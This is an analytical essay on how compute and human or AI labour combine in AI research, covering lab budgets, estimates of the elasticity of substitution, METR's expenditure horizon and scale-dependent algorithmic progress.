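One could treat nearly all cognitive labour in OpenAI's 2024 budget as human, but this was no longer possible by the summer of 2026. OpenAI reported that before June, the coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) in its research organisation had worked fewer hours in total than the organisation's human staff. By mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

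Tunguz (2026) puts the median at $14 a day in late March, so it rose more than 40-fold in less than five months. Most of the rise came late. A chart that Simon Willison reproduces shows the median at about $150 in June and into July, and at roughly $600 by late August.

The median understates average spending because a few researchers use far more than the rest. If daily spending follows a lognormal distribution, as skewed quantities often do, a median of $600 and a 90th percentile of $7,000 imply a mean of about $3,800, or about $940,000 per researcher over 250 working days. These figures use customer prices, which are higher than OpenAI's own costs. At a 50 percent margin, which Epoch AI considers plausible for OpenAI's inference business in 2024, the cost to OpenAI would be about $470,000 per researcher a year, which is significant compared with a salary.

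This money belongs on the labour side of the calculation, because it pays for AI systems doing research work. Consider a laboratory that pays each researcher $1 million and, like OpenAI in 2024, spends $6.40 on experiments for every dollar of pay. Its compute share is 0.87. If it adds $470,000 of research inference per researcher, the share falls to

s = 6.4 / (6.4 + 1 + 0.47) = 0.81

An analyst who counted the inference as experiment compute would still get about 0.87. This error will grow with the inference bill. Anthropic's figures may already contain it, since they combine training, research and internal use. If a fifth of the $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026 went to internal agents, counting that fifth as labour would lower the fraction from 0.55 to 0.44.

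OpenAI's count of agent-days also gives a rough idea of how far the compute share could have moved. Leaving hiring aside, cognitive labour would have grown about fourfold between the start of the year and mid-August if an agent-day were worth as much as a researcher's day, and 1.6-fold if it were worth a fifth as much. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, which is about 2.2-fold over eight months. If OpenAI's experiment compute kept pace, the ratio of labour to compute rose at most 1.9-fold and may have fallen. A 1.9-fold rise would lift the compute share from two thirds to 0.79 if σ is 0.5 and to 0.69 if σ is 0.83. If an agent-day were worth only a fifth of a researcher's day, the share would have fallen for both values of σ.

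Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude wrote 90 percent of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift used an eightfold increase in the second quarter, relative to 2021 to 2024. Either the pace rose sharply within months or Anthropic is counting something different. The increase in code suggests that one part of cognitive labour is becoming abundant, but calculating a compute share from it would require knowing what the agents cost.

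### Where prices and values come apart

Even a complete budget gives the wrong compute share if an input's price differs from what one more unit of it is worth to the laboratory. If an extra chip is worth k times its price, and researchers are worth what they cost, the true ratio of compute's share to researchers' share is k times the ratio of spending on them in the budget.

At present k is probably above one for chips. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic's statement that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, so using a chip for research costs Anthropic the revenue that chip could have earned from customers. In the first half of 2026, each dollar of compute for paying customers brought in about $5.50 after partner fees and marketing. If a research chip could have earned the same and Anthropic still kept it in research, k is at least 5.5, and correcting for this raises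 the fraction from 0.55 to at least 0.87. But $5.50 is an average, and the next customer may pay much less. If k is 2, the corrected fraction is 0.71. The shortage therefore biases budget estimates down, possibly by a lot.

Long contracts make the error vary over time. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips. Its spending in a given quarter thus reflects forecasts its managers made more than a year earlier. They seem to have ordered too little, which puts the cost share below s, but ordering too much would put it above. Some contracts are more flexible. Anthropic can cancel one with SpaceXAI at 90 days' notice from early 2027, for example. But if AI researchers suddenly made experiments much more valuable, the cost share would probably lag behind the true share for a year or more. Anthropic could buy extra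 compute at short notice, but usually at a higher price per unit, so the average price in its accounts also understates the cost of the last chip.

Pay at AI companies includes large premiums for scarce talent, but these do not always distort the compute share. If a laboratory has to pay a researcher $5 million because competitors would pay as much, and it hires until the last researcher is worth $5 million, the cost share is still correct. Premiums distort the share when they buy something other than research. For example, a company may pay a senior researcher to stay so that its secrets do not reach a competitor, which makes labour's share of the budget too high and the compute share too low. Stock adds another distortion, because its value when granted can differ greatly from what the employee eventually receives.

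Limits on hiring have the opposite effect. A laboratory can absorb only so many newcomers before training and managing them slows everyone down. If it stops hiring for this reason, even though another researcher would be worth more than their pay, the compute share of its budget is too high. The share is also too high if the R&D budget includes compute the laboratory bought for other reasons, such as improving a product for the next quarter or holding capacity in reserve for when AI can do more of the research.

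One could test whether all these errors cancel by asking research managers how doubling each input separately would affect progress. Suppose they answered that doubling the researchers would multiply progress by 1.5 and doubling the chips would multiply it by 1.18. The elasticities would be about 0.58 and 0.24, and compute's share of their sum would be 0.29, half the lowest estimate for OpenAI. Either such a laboratory is buying far too many chips for research alone, or its managers misjudge how much chips contribute.

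Trends in the share are also hard to interpret, because the share can change for reasons unrelated to automation. Compute gets cheaper every year while researchers' pay rises. If the price of compute halves relative to pay, a cost-minimising laboratory's share moves from two thirds to 0.59 when σ is 0.5, and to 0.80 when σ is 2. These are real changes in s, but they come from cheaper chips. If labour and compute are complements, cheaper chips push the share down while abundant AI labour pushes it up, and Anthropic's nearly flat fraction could result from both.

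Separating the two requires data on prices as well as spending. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing price index suits AI research, because a suitable one would have to combine rapidly falling compute prices with wages that do not fall. They ask laboratories to publish their total R&D spending and their own price index, and to report separately what they spend on researchers, experiments and research inference.

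## Statistical estimates of how well labour replaces compute

A budget shows the compute share at one moment, but how the share changes over time depends on σ. Economists have tried to estimate σ for AI research in two ways. One is to observe how laboratories change their mix of compute and labour when relative prices change, which works only if laboratories minimise costs. The other is to compare the results of teams that used different mixes, which requires a measure of research output.

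### Four laboratories, 2014 to 2024

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses prices. Under a CES function, a cost-minimising laboratory chooses its inputs so that

ln(E/N) = σ · ln(p_N/p_E) + constant

The slope of a line fitted to data on the two logarithms is therefore an estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research before 2025, so N includes only human staff.

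Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The regressions use 27 firm-years, although the periods listed for the four companies add up to only 25. Little of the information is public, so Whitfill and Wu had to construct most of it:

- Headcount comes from PitchBook, a commercial database of companies. It includes staff who do no research, which is harmless only if their fraction stayed constant.
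- Pay comes from the accounts of DeepMind (2014 to 2023) and OpenAI (2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit), divided by headcount. For other years and firms, they used job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary is 40 percent of total pay.
- The price of compute is the cloud rental price per operation, for the chips each firm was probably using that year.
- Research compute is one third of training compute. Training compute is the sum for all models a firm released in a year, from Epoch AI's database, or the previous year's figure if it released none. The one third comes from a report by The Information about OpenAI's spending in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu apply it to every firm and year.

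The regression gives each firm its own constant, so the estimate comes from changes within firms over time. The estimated σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. The standard error rises to 0.66 in simulations that allow for errors in the guessed data, but σ is still significantly above one.

Whitfill and Wu then try a different measure of compute, because a laboratory that trains ever larger models may need ever larger experiments to improve them. They divide research compute by the compute needed to train that year's models, which gives the number of frontier-scale experiments the laboratory could run. In the regression, they do this by adding training compute as a control. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when the simulated data errors are included. The model does not allow a negative σ, but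 the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour and experiments combine in fixed proportions.

The two estimates imply opposite changes in the compute share when labour grows and compute stays fixed. If the share starts at two thirds and σ is 2.58, a hundredfold increase in labour lowers it to about 0.11. If σ is 0.1, doubling labour raises it from two thirds to 0.999.

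### Why one dataset gives opposite answers

Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to pay, while the cost of a frontier-scale experiment rose. A hypothetical example shows how this produces both results. Suppose the price of compute falls by 90% while a laboratory's pay stays the same. Its research and training compute both grow a thousandfold, and its headcount grows 2.6-fold.

Compute per researcher has then risen about 380-fold in response to a tenfold fall in its price, which implies a σ of 2.58. But each frontier experiment now needs a thousand times as much compute, so it costs 100 times as much despite the lower price of compute. The number of such experiments per researcher has fallen only by a factor of 2.6 in response to this hundredfold price rise, which implies a σ of about 0.2.

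The second result depends heavily on how Whitfill and Wu constructed research compute. Because they set it to one third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments is the same in every year by assumption, as they acknowledge. The consequences are easiest to see in the equation they estimate. Writing T for training compute, it is

ln(T/3) − ln N = constant + b · ln(p_N/p_E) + c · ln T

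where b is the estimate of σ. T appears on both sides, so one can move it to the right and get an equation for headcount alone. The estimate of −0.10 then means that, for a given amount of training compute, headcount was about 0.1 percent higher when relative pay was 1 percent higher. This is a finding about hiring, and it contains no independent information on how many experiments the laboratories ran.

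Whitfill and Wu give a reason to distrust the first result. If it came from the right model, adding training compute as a control should not have changed it, but it did. When they first presented the work on a forum, they leaned toward the frontier version for this reason and concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck. They also conceded that adding a control to a wrong model can make it worse. Because of how the data were constructed, any error in the training figures enters both sides of the equation. This weakens their test further, since the control would have changed the estimate even if the first model were right.

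The choice between the two versions depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models, and these data cannot settle that.

### How firm is either estimate?

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and methods. The table gives their estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sample or method | Observations | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
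|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The raw-compute estimate is less robust than the paper suggests when it describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout. With a different calculation of compute prices, σ drops from above one to 0.89, which is close enough to one that Cobb-Douglas also fits. The estimate from 2020 onward is also statistically compatible with a σ of one. So even if raw compute is the right measure, it is uncertain whether labour and compute are substitutes.

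All the estimates share a problem of common trends. Compute became cheaper in the same years that companies discovered how much larger models could do. The regression cannot separate the two, so it attributes the whole rise in compute per employee to the fall in price. The estimate in the last row of the table is meant to reduce this bias. It uses only the part of each firm's pay that local wages predict, on the assumption that local wages affect a laboratory's choices only through what it must pay its staff. But if local wages also rose over the decade, they would be correlated with everything else that rose.

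Forum readers raised further objections when Whitfill and Wu presented the work. One calculated that their method puts OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, whereas OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that σ is unaffected if the undercount is unrelated to relative prices, but agreed that the gap should reduce confidence in the estimates. That condition is hard to meet when prices follow a steady trend. If the undercount grew tenfold while compute became ten times cheaper relative to pay, the raw-compute estimate of σ would be too low by 1.

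Another reader doubted that laboratories were minimising costs as the model assumes. He guessed that Anthropic would gain more from extra researchers than from extra chips, yet it spends more on chips. He took this as a sign that an assumption had failed, which he thought more likely than a true σ as extreme as −0.10 or 2.58. Whitfill accepted that the cost model might be wrong. Besides facing the hiring limits described earlier, laboratories may get bulk discounts on chips. He thought slow hiring might matter mainly from 2021 to 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding quickly, and suggested controlling for the previous year's headcount. If laboratories could buy chips faster than they could hire, compute per employee rose for a reason unrelated to prices, and the raw-compute estimate is too high.

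Better software could also make experiments cheaper. Whitfill agreed that the first regression would then be wrong, because it understates how much cheaper compute became. If algorithms in the made-up example also became 100 times as efficient, the effective price of compute would fall a thousandfold and effective compute per researcher would rise 38,000-fold, so σ would be about 1.5 instead of 2.58. This correction pulls the estimate toward one but can't take it below one. The correction does not affect the frontier version, because better algorithms raise the effective size of the experiments and of the frontier model equally.

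Even a correct estimate for these years might not apply later. The industry has grown enormously since 2014, and a forecast of automated research must extrapolate across several more orders of magnitude and from human to AI labour. Whitfill agreed that σ may not be constant. If it starts above one and later falls below it, AI research could accelerate for a while and then slow down. The compute share would first fall and then rise, so an early decline would not rule out a later bottleneck.

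The model also treats all labour as identical, so it cannot show whether faster or more capable researchers replace compute more readily than additional researchers do.

### Evidence from published models

Comparing research results directly avoids the need for prices. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) did this for computer vision, using data collected on 151 deep learning models published between 2012 and 2021. Researchers had tested these models on ImageNet, which requires sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, or on MS COCO, which requires locating objects in images.

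For each model, the study estimated the training compute and measured the model's improvement over the earlier models that researchers used as a baseline. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, the study converted an accuracy P into a level of technology, P/(1 − P). For example, a rise in accuracy from 80 to 90 percent raises the level of technology from 4 to 9.

Labour was harder to measure, since three leading researchers bring more skill to a paper than three beginners do. Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to reduce the authors' track records to a single number, which they call human capital, chosen to predict citations and journal quality. They then estimated how a model's improvement depended on compute and human capital, comparing models from the same year so that all the teams had access to roughly the same ideas.

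Across both tasks, 1 percent more compute went with 0.145 percent faster progress, and 1 percent more human capital with 0.278 percent. The standard errors are 0.022 and 0.088. This implies a compute share of

s = 0.145 / (0.145 + 0.278) = 0.34

Different versions of the model give shares between 0.29 and 0.44. In most other American science and engineering, equipment accounts for less than a fifth of research spending.

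One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, by adding a term to a Cobb-Douglas model for how unbalanced each team's inputs were. A team with unbalanced inputs should do worse than Cobb-Douglas predicts if compute and labour are complements (σ < 1), and better if they are substitutes (σ > 1). The estimates clustered tightly around one, and were slightly above it for the tasks with the most data. They are the most direct statistical support for a constant compute share, which σ = 1 implies.

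Estimates that use model accuracy to measure research output may be less informative about research than they seem, because accuracy is a poor measure of new ideas. A team can improve accuracy by training a larger version of an existing model, without discovering anything. Part of compute's measured contribution therefore reflects the benefits of scale, whereas the compute share in growth models concerns the discovery of better algorithms.

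Another weak point is that the measure of human capital has no natural scale, as Besiroglu and colleagues admit. Squaring their measure would keep every team in the same order, but it would halve labour's elasticity and raise the compute share from 0.34 to 0.51. The estimate of σ also depends on the scale.

Errors in the compute data could bias the result in either direction. The figures cover only the final training run of each published model, not the trial runs before it. Unless trbials were a constant fraction of total compute, this omission makes compute look less important than it was. But teams that used a lot of compute may have been more likely to report it and to use it well, which would make compute look more important than it was.

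Besiroglu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to other uses of deep learning, because the same techniques work in many fields and performance improves with scale in similar ways. They are less sure about fields where good data are scarce, since extra compute may help less. Extending the results from their period to an automated laboratory is a bigger step. The compute behind their models varied more than 10,000-fold, so the ratio of labour to compute also varied widely, but all the labour was human and no team had as much of it as an automated laboratory would. Their compute shares are also well below the 0.59 to 0.87 that OpenAI's 2024 budget suggests. If σ were one and both figures described the same kind of research, the shares should be equal.

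### Why a longer record would help only a little

More years of data would help less than one might hope. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) examines the difficulties of fitting the Jones law of motion to data, one of which is that the quantities in the equation tend to grow together. When two explanatory variables have a correlation of c, n observations give only about as much information about their separate effects as n · (1 − c²) observations of uncorrelated variables.

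In American data from 1948 to 2014, productivity and the number of researchers have a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 yearly observations are worth only about three independent ones. Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and β at 5.42 with a standard error of about 2.5. They could not reject, at conventional significance levels, the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. If λ is positive, the data constrain the ratio λ/β much better, at about 0.25.

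σ is even harder to estimate than the share. Years in which staff and chips grow equally fast contain no information about either. In the regression with frontier experiments, σ is hard to estimate because relative prices and training compute have both followed strong trends. If their correlation were 0.9, the 27 observations would estimate σ about as precisely as five observations in which the two were uncorrelated.

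Erdil and colleagues also warn that researchers often do not know which inputs to count. Researchers who relate software progress to the number of programmers may credit them with gains that came from more experiments. For chess programs, researchers could count only the developers of the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software, and the narrower group can grow much faster when a field is young. Output is also hard to measure, because a new algorithm may save far more compute on a large problem than on a small one, so no single number describes its efficiency.

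The regression on the four laboratories uses only inputs and prices, so it does not require a measure of output. But it relies on the assumption that managers already know how much each input contributes and spend accordingly.

### Experiments that could measure σ

An experiment can change compute and labour separately, which rarely happens in historical data. In August 2025 Whitfill and Wu announced plans for randomised trials to estimate σ. One simple design would randomly assign research teams to four groups: a control group, one with four times the compute, one with four times the labour, and one with four times both. The table shows each group's expected research effort relative to the control group if the compute share starts at one half.

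| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the labour | 1.6 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Four times the compute | 1.6 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Four times both | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Product of the two separate gains | 2.56 | 4 | 5.06 |

The two inputs are complements if the gain from increasing both exceeds the product of the separate gains, and substitutes if it is smaller. Duplicated effort (a λ below one) shrinks all the gains but does not change whether the joint gain or the product is larger, so the test does not require knowing λ.

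The practical obstacle is the number of teams required. If the output of equally equipped teams varies with a standard deviation of about 50 percent and no effort is duplicated, detecting a σ of 0.5 by the usual statistical standards would take about 160 teams. Detecting a σ of 0.83, the lower end of Davidson's preferred range, would take about 3,400. No laboratory could spare that many human teams, but the difference between mild complementarity and none matters a great deal once labour has grown a thousandfold.

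Using AI systems as researchers makes larger trials possible, because a laboratory can run many copies of the same system on the same problem. It could give some copies more chips for experiments and others more inference for thinking, then compare the results. TasteVal's test of Opus 5.0, described earlier, varied the inference but not the experiment budget. A trial that varied both would measure how well AI labour replaces experiments, which is the quantity that matters for automated research. But it would probably have to use small models to be affordable, and if the system tested made poor use of extra thinking time, the trial would understate how well later systems' labour will replace experiments.

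Asking research managers is much cheaper than running a trial, but the question has to be about large changes. With a starting share of one half, doubling the labour multiplies research effort by 1.33 if σ is 0.5, 1.41 if σ is 1, and 1.46 if σ is 2, and no manager can judge progress that precisely. Ten times the labour multiplies it by 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3, which are far enough apart to be informative. But few managers have ever seen a tenfold increase in staff without a matching increase in chips, so their answers would themselves be guesses about σ.

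### What METR's expenditure horizon measures

METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) shows what a test with AI researchers could look like, although METR designed it to answer a different question. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent gives better value than people only below this budget.

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two frequent contributors suggested that a further 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, this costs about $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. METR then started six agents from the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds, and gave them continuous access to 32 Nvidia H100 chips. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR estimated their horizons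 at between zero and $3,000.

The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final algorithms. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but these were small compared with what people had already invested in the contest. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which came out later. The results were therefore out of date by October 2026 as a measure of the best agents' abilities.

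The expenditure horizon compares AI labour with human labour, but it does not measure how well either replaces experiments. In a related note, METR (2026) describes each agent or person by a function that gives the score for any level of spending. This spending combines the cost of experiments and the cost of thinking, so the function cannot show what would happen if one rose while the other stayed fixed. An agent with a high horizon might think well and run few experiments, or it might run a great many.

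Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. This fraction would equal the compute share, s, in a fully automated laboratory that minimises costs, but METR's agents were not minimising costs. They had the chips available at all times, and METR thinks they ran more experiments than they needed. The figure is therefore more likely to be above the true share for this problem than below it.

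The $2,500 human figure covers only labour, while the agents' costs include their experiments, so the method may understate how competitive the agents are. METR measures only agents that work alone, and says that a trial comparing people with and without AI help would be very informative but difficult to organise.

The same set-up could produce an estimate of σ if METR gave the agents separate budgets for chips and for inference, and repeated the runs with different combinations of the two. The speedrun suits this because a single training run takes less than two minutes and progress has been fairly regular. But because its runs are so short, it is a poor guide to research in which one experiment occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

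## Whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models

The two estimates of σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* differ because one uses raw compute and the other uses the number of experiments that can be run at the scale of the largest models. Forecasts of the compute share also depend on which measure is used. Better algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers on its chips. If they also let it run more experiments on those chips, labour may never outgrow the supply of experiments, which is the comparison that matters for the share.

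### How cheaper experiments affect the share

Consider a fully automated laboratory with fixed chips for experiments, E, and for AI researchers, I. Let its effective experiment compute be E · A^θ, where θ is the percentage rise in useful experimentation per chip that comes from 1 percent better algorithms. Labour is still A · I, so research effort is

R = F(E · A^θ, A · I)

and the odds formula for the compute share becomes

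s/(1 − s) = [a/(1 − a)] · (E/I)^ρ · A^(−ρ(1 − θ))

If θ is one, labour and effective experiments grow together, so the compute share stays constant even under strong complementarity. If θ is zero, better algorithms help only the researchers, and the full bottleneck returns. The table shows the results for intermediate values of θ when A rises a hundredfold and the compute share starts at two thirds.

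| θ | Share if ρ = −1 | Research effort if ρ = −1 | Share if ρ = −0.2 | Research effort if ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 1.5 times | 0.83 | 3.1 times |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 4.7 times | 0.80 | 7.8 times |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 14 times | 0.76 | 19 times |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 41 times | 0.72 | 45 times |
| 1 | 0.67 | 100 times | 0.67 | 100 times |

Under complementarity, the compute share still rises toward one eventually if θ is below one. But research effort no longer has a ceiling if θ is above zero, because effort grows roughly as A^θ once the share is close to one. With θ at 0.5 and strong complementarity, research effort rises 14-fold on the same chips by the time the share reaches 0.95. Software progress can therefore be fast even when the share is near one, and predicting whether it will stall requires knowing θ as well as σ.

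Moving chips between experiments and AI researchers has little effect on this. In the earlier formula for the best split, the exponent on A changes from 1 − σ to (1 − σ)(1 − θ), so the laboratory has less reason to shift chips toward experiments when θ is high.

### What determines θ

The largest model's effective training compute is A · T, where T is the compute in its training run. Suppose a useful experiment needs effective compute in proportion to (A · T)^κ. The laboratory's effective experiment budget, A · E, then pays for a number of experiments proportional to

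A · E/(A · T)^κ = E · A^(1 − κ) · T^(−κ)

so θ equals 1 − κ. If useful experiments can stay the same size while the largest models grow, κ is zero and θ is one. If they have to grow in proportion, κ is one and θ is zero.

The case for a high θ starts with tests that have a fixed target. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants always train a model to the same quality, so each new record also shortens the run on which they test the next idea. Commercial laboratories also run some tests with a fixed target, such as checking whether new code gives the same results as the old code but faster. For other questions, they can train a series of small models and extrapolate.

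Extrapolation raises θ only if the fraction of the frontier's compute that an informative run needs keeps shrinking, for example because AI researchers become better at predicting large runs from small ones. Whitfill and Wu include extrapolation in their count of frontier experiments as a multiplier, x. If a run with a thousandth of the frontier's compute is informative enough, x is 1,000 and the laboratory can run 1,000 times as many tests. But if the fraction stays at a thousandth, experiments still have to grow in step with the largest models, and θ remains zero.

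The case for a low θ is that laboratories care about performance at the frontier. With κ at one, A cancels out of the formula, and the number of frontier-scale runs a laboratory can do is proportional to E/T, which falls as training runs use more chips or last longer. Cunningham and colleagues cite a four- to fivefold annual increase in training compute since 2010, compared with the 3.3-fold growth in the stock of AI chips mentioned earlier. If experiment compute grew only as fast as the chip stock, it would allow between a sixth and a third fewer frontier-scale runs each year. This estimate is rough because the two growth rates cover different periods. Some old discoveries may also stop working. Whitfill and Wu mention that algorithms that suit a model the size of GPT-2 might be bad for one the size of GPT-4, in which case research has to replace lost gains as well as add new ones.

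### Gains that depend on scale

So far the discussion of θ has treated A as one number, but an algorithm can save far more compute in a large training run than in a small one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced the modern components of a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, one at a time with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). Together, the improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 relative to an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers displaced. Multiplying the individual savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous published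 estimates for the changes they did not test, such as better data, the total was only about 76.

They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at an easy loss target to 29 times at a harder one. When extrapolated to the training compute of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, all the innovations they considered give a total gain of 3,360 times. Measured in logarithms, 88 percent of that gain comes from two changes whose value depends on scale, the switch to Transformers and a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data.

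These figures allow a rough estimate of θ. At 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at only about 20 times. If all experiments had stayed that small, algorithms would have made them 20 times cheaper while making frontier training 3,360 times cheaper, which gives

θ = ln 20/ln 3,360 = 0.37

Cunningham and colleagues summarise the same research as progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, which gives a θ of 0.44. Larger experiments benefited more, and for runs of about 10^19 operations, a thousandth of the 2023 frontier, the fitted curves imply a gain of roughly 350-fold and a θ of about 0.7. All three values assume that useful experiments never have to grow, and θ is lower if they do.

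The extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude of compute and is based on experiments that took three days on eight GPUs. Changing the difference between the two scaling exponents by a quarter moves the total gain from 485 to 35,860 times, even if the curves are fixed at their measured level at 10^16 operations. θ depends on logarithms, so it moves much less, from 0.48 to 0.29. A bigger worry is that the LSTMs may have been badly tuned. Gundlach and colleagues found little research on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that a thorough search for better settings could narrow the gap.

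*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, found almost no sign of changing exponents. In its data on published models, a version of its statistical model that allowed progress only through the exponents predicted new cases about as well as one with no algorithmic progress at all. I give more weight to the controlled comparison here because compute and release dates rise together in published models, so a gain that came from scale can easily look like one that came with time.

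Scale dependence also limits small experiments less than these numbers suggest, because a laboratory often needs to know only which of two methods is better. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM even at the easier target, so a small test would have picked the right architecture, though it would have understated the advantage. Small tests mislead when the method that does worse at small scale does better at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility, but their results suggest it was not typical of recent years, because Transformers with and without the main component changes since 2017 improved with scale at nearly the same rate. θ could be close to one for small improvements of that kind, but it would be much lower for another change as large as the switch to Transformers.

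### When better algorithms have nothing to run on

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the work behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, models capability as a linear function of the logarithm of training compute. An improvement that raises the whole line gives every developer the same gain, while one that makes the line steeper gives more to developers with more compute. A developer with a fixed stock of chips therefore gains less from a steeper line if that stock is small.

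Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version in an appendix. Growth models usually assume that capability, C, depends on the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, A · T. Suppose instead that

C = min(A, T) · T

With T at 1,000, raising A from 100 to 1,000 makes capability ten times as high. If A rises further, capability stays at T², or one million, until the laboratory gets more training compute. This limit is separate from the compute share. A laboratory could have plenty of experiments, a low and constant s, and a growing number of good algorithms that it lacks the chips to use.

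Cunningham and colleagues say the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues conclusively rules out the usual product form, but the result depends too heavily on one architectural change and a long extrapolation to be conclusive. They also offer a more hopeful reading of the evidence, which economists would call directed technical change. Laboratories may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had little reason to look for such algorithms and no way to test them. AI researchers with a fixed stock might instead look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

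This reading is hard to test with past data, since compute grew throughout the period. The component changes since 2017 are slight evidence against it, because the ones Gundlach and colleagues tested helped about equally at every scale, even though compute was growing fast in those years. But they tested only a handful of changes, and left out new training data and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word.

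Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale dependence can support an argument for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model. If large gains require growing compute, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips will miss them. But leading laboratories already have huge numbers of chips, and a new architecture might be worth far more to them than small-scale progress suggests.

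### What slower compute growth would reveal

One might hope to learn θ from how software progress responds when compute grows more slowly. The main model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which experiment compute is the only research input, shows why this is difficult. Adding cheaper experiments to their law of motion gives

dA/dt ∝ (E · A^θ)^λ · A^(1 − β) = E^λ · A^(1 − (β − θλ))

We can estimate only the combination β − θλ from the data. If experiment compute and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, β equals λ when θ is zero and 2λ when θ is one. In the second case, ideas have been getting harder to find twice as fast as in the first, but experiments have needed less compute, which has offset half of the effect. A slowdown in compute growth would not help us tell the two cases apart, because both imply the same path for A.

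The model's forecasts therefore do not depend on knowing θ, as long as compute remains the only input that matters. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model predicts that an AI system able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and that one with 80 percent reliability will arrive seven years later than it otherwise would. No slowdown of this kind has yet tested these predictions.

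They did test one of the model's assumptions, that a given percentage increase in training compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, across about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95 percent after they adjusted for how much training data each model had relative to its size. Slopes should be similar if better algorithms are worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. But the horizons level off somewhat for the largest models. Both families are also Transformers from 2024, so the result is little evidence about the effect of changing the architecture.

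### Do results from small models carry over?

The best-known failure of small experiments was about how to divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers extrapolated from small models and concluded that developers should spend most additional compute on larger models. Developers who followed this advice trained several large models on too little text. DeepMind researchers corrected the advice in 2022, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction was worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets. Later work traced the error largely to choices that distort results for small models, such as how to count parameters and how long to warm up the learning rate. More careful analysis of small runs might have caught the error, which weakens the episode as evidence for a low θ.

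Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how much care such extrapolation takes. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on a model with 268 million. The results depended mainly on how thoroughly they searched for good training settings, such as the learning rate. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Smaller models are more sensitive to these settings. About 8 percent of random combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 percent at 134 million.

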